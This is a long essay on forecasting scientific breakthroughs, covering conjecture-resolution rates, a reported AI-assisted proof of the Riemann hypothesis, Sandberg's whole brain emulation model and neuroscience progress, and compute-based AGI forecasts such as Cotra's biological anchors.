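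Moore's law is a strange example of hard work, because engineers kept it going with thousands of good ideas. It was predictable because no single idea mattered very much. Perhaps the useful distinction is between projects that need many small insights and those that need a few large ones.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a project needs k ideas, one after another, and that the wait for each is random, with the same average m and the same chance of ending in any year. Then

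average total wait = k × m

standard deviation = √k × m

If the project needs one idea with an average wait of 100 years, the standard deviation is also 100 years. A quarter of such projects would finish within 29 years, and another quarter would take more than 139. If the project instead needs a hundred ideas with an average wait of a year each, the average total is still 100 years, but the standard deviation is only ten. The steady gains that researchers have measured in the efficiency of AI algorithms may come from many small ideas averaging out in this way. The model assumes that the waits are independent and that the forecaster knows how many ideas remain, but forecasters rarely know that number for a new technology.

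Mathematics is a good place to look for real waiting times, because conjectures and proofs usually have dates. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The simplest rule that fitted was a constant chance of about 1% a year:

P(still open after t years) = e^(−0.01t)

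This gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years, the time after which half of all conjectures would still be open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) also used conjectures from Wikipedia and got a half-life of 117 years, which means that about 0.6% of open conjectures are resolved each year. Bergal suggested that such figures could be a starting estimate for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these resemble mathematical ones.

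Both estimates are shaky. People remember a conjecture partly because it was hard, so the lists probably leave out many that mathematicians proved within a few years. Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. This makes it hard to tell whether mathematicians had become more productive. Three other formulas fitted the data about as well as the constant rate. Hisano and Sornette judged the data too sparse, and conditions too changeable, to support a meaningful conclusion.

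A constant rate would also be little help in forecasting any particular proof, because it implies that a conjecture open for 150 years is no closer to a solution than one posed yesterday. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar complaint about AI, that there is no clear metric of how far away success is.

Such forecasts can easily go wrong. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) Their sample left out every problem that was still open. Hisano and Sornette included open problems and got 41%. They said they had allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but the constant rate alone also gives 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to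 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, so at that constant rate the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only about 11%. The problem was still open in late November 2026.

The total output of science may be steadier than the timing of any one discovery. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, argue that knowledge as a whole has grown at a constant pace. Yet the first four entries in their list of conjectures proved since 1960 took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years to prove. A forecaster could know the pace of mathematics accurately and still have no idea when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

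### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

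Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of the year. Claude itself was overconfident when asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, answering 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

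One surprising event doesn't prove that a probability was wrong. If the chance of a proof had been the same every year, a median of 2035 would have implied a chance of about 7% in the first year, and events that unlikely do happen. Mowshowitz also cautioned that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. Still, a constant rate of 1% a year, as in Hisano and Sornette's data, would have been even further off, and forecasts about AI and mathematics had been too cautious before. In late 2025 a Metaculus question that isinlor posted in 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, stood at 38%, with 230 forecasters. The question was answered on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the solution an incredible accomplishment.

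Experts had disagreed widely about what AI would do over a much longer period. In a survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave it a 30% chance.

The proof had precursors, but they came only a few months before it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had found a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, each solving an open problem. According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), one concerned a weaker version of the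 hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with another OpenAI result announced that day and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Häggström still described the announcement of the proof as a huge surprise.

### Whether computing power can buy ideas

Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes something like this. He had combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. One step needed a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude suggested making the chain √X long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians,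 and said there were tens of such moments.

If AI can have ideas like these, then more computing power may produce more of them, and insight starts to look more like hard work. The speed of recent progress supports this. At a rate of 1% a year, the 84 open conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's list would yield less than one solution a year. OpenAI released hundreds of solutions in a day, although they came from a much larger pool of problems, many of them less famous. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes frontier AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

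Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. An AI can therefore try many approaches and quickly discard the failures, with the prompt feedback that Shanteau's experts needed. Williams raised the possibility that the abilities behind the proof don't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

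Neuroscience has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. If an AI proposes a rule for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, someone has to test the rule against recordings from living tissue, which take time and money to collect. More computing power would produce more proposals but not more recordings. AI could still help a great deal if laboratories already have data that nobody has fully understood.

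Computing power also may not deserve all the credit. Alpöge chose the problem and supplied the starting idea, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working without AI on a different proof, in a manuscript of more than 900 pages. By his own account, it was far from ready and had many problems. If it turns out to be right, humans could have proved the hypothesis without AI at about the same time, which forecasters also failed to foresee.

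Even if computing power can produce new ideas, forecasters need to know how much it takes. Someone forecasting emulation can at least estimate the operations per second required, however uncertain the estimate, but nobody had a comparable number for the Riemann hypothesis. In the week after the proof, the odds in prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought that the new odds were an overreaction and that the old ones had been too low.

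If researchers find a reliable relation between computing power and the difficulty of the ideas it can produce, AGI will become easier to forecast, because forecasters will be able to estimate how much computing power its missing ideas require. The effect on emulation is less straightforward, because better AI might supply the missing rules for modelling neurons, and forecasting that stage would then also require forecasting AI.

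## How forecasts of brain emulation have fared

Sandberg's 2014 model combines computing, scanning and neuroscience in a single forecast of when human brain emulation will arrive. Most of its dates are still decades away, so nobody can score them yet, but twelve years of evidence bear on its assumptions.

### Sandberg's model, step by step

In the model, emulation arrives once a project can afford a fast enough computer, scan a human brain in enough detail, and turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg was unsure when any of these would happen, so his program drew random values for each, calculated an arrival date, and repeated the process 100,000 times. Each run has five steps:

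1. Choose a level of detail. The draw centres on electrophysiology, the level that tracks ion channels and currents, and usually lands within about one level of it. This determines the computing speed required, C.
2. Choose a computing budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Choose a future for computing. The program takes a random sample of historical data on computing speed per dollar and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. If M(t) is the speed that a dollar buys in year t, the hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C.
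4. Choose a year within the next thirty for serious research on scanning to begin, and add the time it takes to make scanning work.
5. To the same starting year, add a second and more variable length of time for learning how to turn a scan into a model.

Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Emulation has to wait for the slowest of hardware, scanning and neuroscience, which makes an early date much less likely. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be only 12.5%. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model, because scanning and neuroscience start in the same year and so tend to be early or late together. Hardware came last in 56% of the model's runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

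The model's median date differs between versions of the paper, so some writers give it as 2064 and others as 2059. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 used computing data from the economist William Nordhaus. Version 1.2 switched to data from Koh and Magee and added an appendix that replaces the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential.

| Version | 25% of successful runs by | 50% by | 75% by | Runs that never succeed |
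|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus data, S-curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Koh and Magee data, S-curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Plain exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The version with the median of 2059 is less optimistic than that date suggests, because its dates cover only the 49% of runs in which computers ever become good enough. Counting every run, it gives emulation about a 25% chance by 2059, while the main version gives a 40% chance by 2064. Sandberg warned against treating the failure rates as serious estimates and described the model's inputs as "the author's own guesses".

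### The floor on computing costs

The economist Robin Hanson quoted the 2059 version on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and objected to the S-shaped curve, in which the cost of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040. In many runs, it would then remain cheaper for eons to grow a brain in a womb than to run one on a manufactured device. Hanson found this "crazy implausible". He accepted that progress might slow, but not that it would soon stop for good. He also complained that the money available to a project never grows, which seems to imply that the economy stops growing too.

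The floor on costs matters more than the fixed budget. A budget growing by 3% a year would take about 78 years to grow tenfold, whereas the price of ordinary computing has fallen tenfold about every six years. Growing budgets would therefore change the date very little while computing was still getting cheaper, but they would eventually allow a run to reach the target if its costs had stopped falling just short of it.

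Without the floor, every run succeeds, because an exponential eventually passes any requirement, but the median moves from 2064 to 2115. A single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing follows the slow long-run average and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg could have got earlier dates by fitting separate exponentials to different periods, but he pointed out that anyone free to place a break near the end of the data can justify almost any rate of progress.

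The S-curves don't agree much with one another either. By 2100, when nearly all of them have levelled off, the middle 90% run from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar. The top of that range is physically absurd. One of Sandberg's footnotes puts the limit for a computer that stores each bit in a single atom at about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy trillions of kilograms of such a computer. The spread shows how weakly the historical data constrain the curve, but the extreme values have little effect on the median, since hardware isn't the last requirement to be met in runs with such fast computers.

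### What the forecasts left out

*Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) argues that emulation needs a network of other technologies and that most forecasts consider only some of them. One slow technology that nobody included could hold up all the others. Even without an obvious bottleneck, a long list of requirements lowers the odds. If emulation needs ten independent technologies and each has a 90% chance of being ready by 2064, the chance that all ten are ready is 35%. Alstott also argued that forecasters can identify bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. A technology thirty years behind the rest will stand out even if every estimate is off by ten years.

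Computer memory may be one of these bottlenecks. Sandberg's model includes only processing speed, because he thought it very likely that computers would have enough storage many years before they were fast enough. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than processing speed, were the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. They estimated that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation has to run on several chips that constantly exchange signals. These figures are for neurons with at most five compartments. At the finer detail Sandberg had in mind, speed could still be a tighter limit than memory.

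The cost of scanning is a larger omission. Sandberg's project budget covers only computing, though he suggested adding a scanning budget in a later version. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, has since estimated in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first complete wiring map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, extrapolating from current prices. That is a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. Scanning was the last requirement to be met in only 8% of Sandberg's runs, but the model counts only the time needed to develop the technology and leaves out the time needed to raise the money.

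Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, thought the future of emulation depended most on whether engineers could develop tiny probes to collect data inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties. In the one they judged most likely, emulation exists by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

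The 2063 date is close to Sandberg's median but provides little independent support for it. Eth and colleagues chose 2063 in advance as the end of a fifty-year period, and the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well below half.

### Mapping and recording since 2008

Researchers have made the clearest progress in mapping brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of a worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Instruments also record data from living brains about a hundred times faster than in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled. The table shows how far each kind of work has got.

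| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, only partly checked | About a million |
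| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples from patients |

Most of the work in a large map is proofreading, which means correcting the mistakes software makes when it traces neurons through the images. The newest fly map covers the 166,700 neurons of a male's brain and nerve cord. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), it took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. That is roughly half an hour of proofreading per neuron. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain by hand would take about one and a half million person-years.

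A forecaster could extrapolate the fall in cost per neuron, from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2024, which is a tenfold drop about every 17 years. Schons calculates that a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion at $10 per neuron, and that a human one would require a price of one cent per neuron for a similar total. For mice, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. Getting from there to $10 takes two tenfold reductions, so the trend points to about 2060.

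But a new method may make the trend irrelevant, as happened with genome sequencing. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that Schons says cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. If it did so across a whole mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from $1,000 to about $12.50 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now expects the entire map to cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

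Recording is harder than scanning because a laboratory can take years to scan dead tissue but has to capture neural activity in a living animal as it happens, often through tissue that scatters light. No method has yet recorded every spike from at least 90% of any animal's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that single-cell recordings of whole mammalian brains will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Eth and colleagues were therefore right to treat recording in living brains as a major uncertainty. The alternative is to infer a large brain's activity from its structure, using rules learned from small animals.

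Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation.

### The worm mapped in 1986

The worm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, is the best test of whether a complete map of a nervous system is enough to emulate it. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They traced its neurons with coloured pens on printed images and combined pieces from several worms. Their map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, through which electrical signals pass directly between cells.

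Nobody has emulated the worm in the forty years since the map, but computing power was not the obstacle. Schons estimates that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times what the worm needs. A forecaster who looked only at computing and mapping would have expected an emulated worm by about 1990.

One reason is that much of the worm's signalling doesn't follow the wiring between its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on neurons with light and watched how others in the worm's head responded. The researchers measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and as of 2025 no simulation included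 them. Modellers also lack basic measurements of how most of the worm's neurons respond to current, so OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to use values from other species. It produced a virtual worm that could crawl, but information flowed only from the neurons to the body.

The virtual worm in BAAIWorm (2024) senses a chemical and moves towards it in a zigzag, as real worms do. The model includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each in fine detail. BAAIWorm set the strengths of the connections by adjusting them until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than deriving them from the map of the worm's wiring. The model reproduces only one kind of behaviour, while a living worm also sleeps, searches for food and learns which smells to avoid.

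Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 animals, without modeling the biology. The predictions stay accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, and each doubling of the data cuts the error by a factor of 1.57. At that rate, extending the predictions to 180 steps, nine times as far, would take nearly five doublings, which means recording roughly 8,400 worms, about 30 times as many.

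The worm shows that a wiring map isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible. Scientists could not switch on individual worm neurons with light until 2005, and very few people have worked on the problem. The worm is also hard to record, because its head swings from side to side and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons argues that larger animals can be easier to record. Still, in the terms of Sandberg's model, hardware and scanning were both ready by 1986, and neuroscience is at least forty years behind.

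### Claims about flies, mice and people

Some accounts describe the fly models of 2026 as finished emulations. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) calls the fruit fly "the first animal with a working digital brain" in a summary of Eon's virtual fly. But it also reports that the virtual fly can't form a memory, because nothing in the model changes the strength of its synapses. This is another way the model falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard.

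For a 2024 fly model with a narrower goal, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sent simulated sugar signals into taste neurons and let the activity spread through the connectome. The response matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced activity involved in grooming. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was kept silent so it wouldn't interfere with feeding. The experiment is good evidence that wiring explains some simple circuits, but it provides little evidence about flying, courtship or learning.

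The new male fly map led to faster but weaker demonstrations. Within two days of its publication in September 2026, a graduate student named Evan Smith had used GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a virtual fly in the video game Minecraft. 新智元 concluded that emulation was coming within reach of personal projects. The speed of this work reflects how easily people can download a map and write code with AI, not how closely the model matches a fly. Mineault found that a virtual fly that played Beat Saber had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and that it hardly used its visual input.

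For mice, Schons reports only models of parts of the brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a whole mouse brain. Researchers at Fudan University have shown that computers can simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Their simulation used 14,000 graphics chips, ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the network is not a copy of any particular person's brain. The researchers had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

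### Which trend to follow

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years since the 1950s. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. This is one of the few forecasts relevant to emulation whose target date has arrived, and it has held up well. Musacchio (2026) notes in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

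The doubling time is less certain than that success suggests. The website of Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years. In xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), one set of electrode data yields a doubling time of 4.5 years with one statistical model and 3.6 years with a second model, one that allows progress to speed up. Stevenson reanalysed the data and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) used only recordings made after 1990 and found a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active.

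These differences become very large over a long extrapolation. Each recording row below extends its source's projection at a constant rate until it covers every neuron in the brain. The last row shows when $1 million would buy enough speed to run an electrophysiological model, based on the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers. For the mouse, the required speed is scaled down in proportion to its number of neurons.

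| Series | Doubling time | Starting point | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, Stevenson and Kording | 7.4 years | 1,000 neurons in 2026 | 2145 | 2221 |
| Electrodes, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 5.2 years | 10,000 neurons in 2035 | 2101 | 2155 |
| Electrodes, xcorr | 3.6 years | 1 million neurons in 2045 | 2067 | 2104 |
| Imaging, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 1.6 years | 10 million neurons in 2035 | 2039 | 2056 |
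| Computing speed per dollar | 1.9 years | 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023 | 2048 | 2068 |

A forecast based on computing trends puts human brain emulation in 2068. One based on electrode trends gives a date 36 to 153 years later, and one based on imaging trends gives a date earlier than either. The spread of dates for mice is similar to the range in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), which puts whole-brain recordings between two decades and a century away.

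The fast imaging trend isn't directly comparable to the electrode trend. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) cautions that "recording from N neurons" now means different things for different methods. Electrodes record individual spikes to the millisecond, while the most common kind of imaging takes between one and thirty pictures a second and misses many spikes. Light also scatters in tissue, so an imaging method that works near the surface of a mouse's brain can't simply be extended to the centre of a human one. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings used the same type of probe, and the electrode trend would look quite different without it.

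Emulation also may not require either trend to reach its endpoint. Scientists may never have to record a whole human brain if they learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, but faster computers won't help if they can't. To choose which trend to extrapolate, forecasters therefore have to decide which problem will be solved last, and they can't determine that from the trend data.

### What neuroscientists expect

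Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 people who had presented at a conference on computational neuroscience. Their definition of an emulation was close to Sandberg and Bostrom's, but required that nobody be able to distinguish its behaviour from the original's. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, and did the same for a mouse and a human.

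| Species | 10% confident (median answer) | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look, because participants had to choose from a fixed list. The options ran in ten-year steps to 2095, followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never", so someone whose estimate was 2112 would have had to pick 2125.

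Even so, these neuroscientists were much less optimistic than Sandberg's model. The median participant gave human emulation only a 10% chance by 2075, eleven years after the model's 50% date. Part of the gap comes from the model's condition that emulation is possible, but that can't explain most of it, because only about 10% of participants gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable. The neuroscientists may also have considered practical problems that the model leaves out, but they had no more feedback on this kind of forecast than the AI experts whose record was so poor.

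Schons is more optimistic than either. He expects an accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows an error of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. His emulations would be generic, built from many individuals' data, so they would not preserve anyone's memories or personality. The survey asked about copying a particular individual, which is harder and should take longer.

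### How AI could change the date

No input to Sandberg's model depends on progress in AI. But AI has already changed the cost of mapping, and a capable enough system might also design experiments and control laboratory robots.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process. Emulation has dozens of steps that have to happen in order, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as chemistry and physics allow. Suppose the remaining work would take 30 years, 12 of them in laboratory steps that AI can't shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 12 years, so it could go at most two and a half times as fast. The limit is higher if AI can reduce the number of experiments, but nobody can estimate that reduction well until scientists know which details of the brain matter.

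A forecaster can include AI by considering the futures with and without it. Let E be the arrival of emulation by some date and A the arrival of AGI well before then:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

For example, someone might think emulation has a 60% chance by 2065 if AGI arrives by 2035, and a 20% chance otherwise. If they give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, their forecast for emulation is 40%. If they become 90% sure of AGI by then, it rises to 56%, though they have learned nothing about brains. The emulation forecast is independent of the AGI forecast only if the two conditional probabilities are the same. Schons's argument is a reason to think they are close, but not that they are equal.

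Some people think that emulation research could also affect when AGI arrives. The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress would speed up AI, because extracting some of the brain's capabilities is much easier than copying a whole person. Carboncopies suggests that if making AI systems larger stops being cost-effective, AGI may need ideas from the human brain. But because so few people work on emulation, AI is likely to affect when emulation arrives much more than emulation research affects when AGI does.

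## Forecasting AGI from the computing power of the brain

A forecaster can try to measure how far away AGI is by using the brain's computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation a brain does, assumes that a machine of similar ability will need about as much, and works out when computers will reach that amount. The forecast uses only the brain's computing power, so nobody has to scan a brain or copy its design. If the method works, premise 5 is false.

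### Moravec's estimate

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who compared AI with flight, made a forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and scaled up to estimate that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

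Moravec was right about the supercomputer, but nobody had a humanlike program to run on it. At the price per FLOP/s of Roadrunner, the 2008 machine at Los Alamos, $10 million bought about 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times what he thought a humanlike computer needed.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) treated this as a failed forecast of AGI, writing an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, called this uncharitable in a comment on the essay and quoted Moravec's book, which gives 2010 as the date for the hardware. Christiano read Moravec as expecting the effects of AI between 2010 and 2030. On that reading, Moravec's 2010 is like the dates in the emulation roadmap, the earliest year in which one resource is sufficient.

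Moravec's figure also covers only the computation needed to run a mind. In 1988 programmers wrote most AI systems by hand, and a program was ready to use once written. Developers now first train a neural network by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over enormous amounts of data, which takes far more computation than using the network once. A forecast for such systems therefore also needs an estimate of the computation required for training.

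### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that number in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. She asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This defines the model by its impact rather than its abilities, though later writers usually treat her dates as forecasts for AGI.

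According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra first estimated how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and then when someone could pay for it. For the first estimate, she took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There is no single right way to count this, so she used six, which she called biological anchors. The totals are in FLOP, not FLOP per second.

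| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
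| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. At roughly 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, over the approximately 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. The estimate assumes that one run of evolution is enough, which the selection effect described earlier gives some reason to doubt. The lifetime anchor is so low that it implies a substantial chance that a model trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, would already have been transformative.

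The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They start from how much computation a brain does per second and estimate how much experience a network of that size would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × data points × horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words when reading. The horizon length is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A trainer can mark a guess at the next word immediately, but might wait months to find out whether a business plan was any good. Cotra considered horizons from one subjective second to a billion, or about 32 years, and called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. Each step in the table, from short to medium and from medium to long, raises the requirement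 about 300-fold.

For the second part, she projected three trends:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

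Combining these with the anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### The same arithmetic as the emulation roadmap

Apart from its probabilities, this is the date formula that Sandberg and Bostrom used for emulation. GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's range is close to 10^35 FLOP, twelve tenfold increases above GPT-3. The decade time is now the time that effective compute takes to grow tenfold, where effective compute is the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 combine to increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, which gives a decade time of 2.5 years.

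So AGI does have a metric, but it depends on an assumption that emulation doesn't need. An emulation gets its knowledge and skills from the scan, because the brain has already learned them. The network in Cotra's forecast has to learn everything from the beginning, so the forecast works only if a big enough network, given enough training, becomes as capable as a brain of the same size. This assumption is the counterpart of premise 4, but it concerns missing ideas about learning rather than about neurons.

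Cotra's target is also vaguer. The medians of her anchors span thirteen powers of ten, while the computing requirements for the levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom took most seriously span seven, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that forecasts like these fail for the same reason whichever biological quantity they use. In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of available computing power. He argued that they have no graph of the growth in knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI would take at each level of it, and that ignorance of any one of the three factors is enough to ruin the forecast.

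He also denied that the brain's use of computation is much of a guide to a machine's. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison is obviously useless because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky expected that someone who knew how brains and future AGIs used computation would find it equally useless to compare how many operations they perform.

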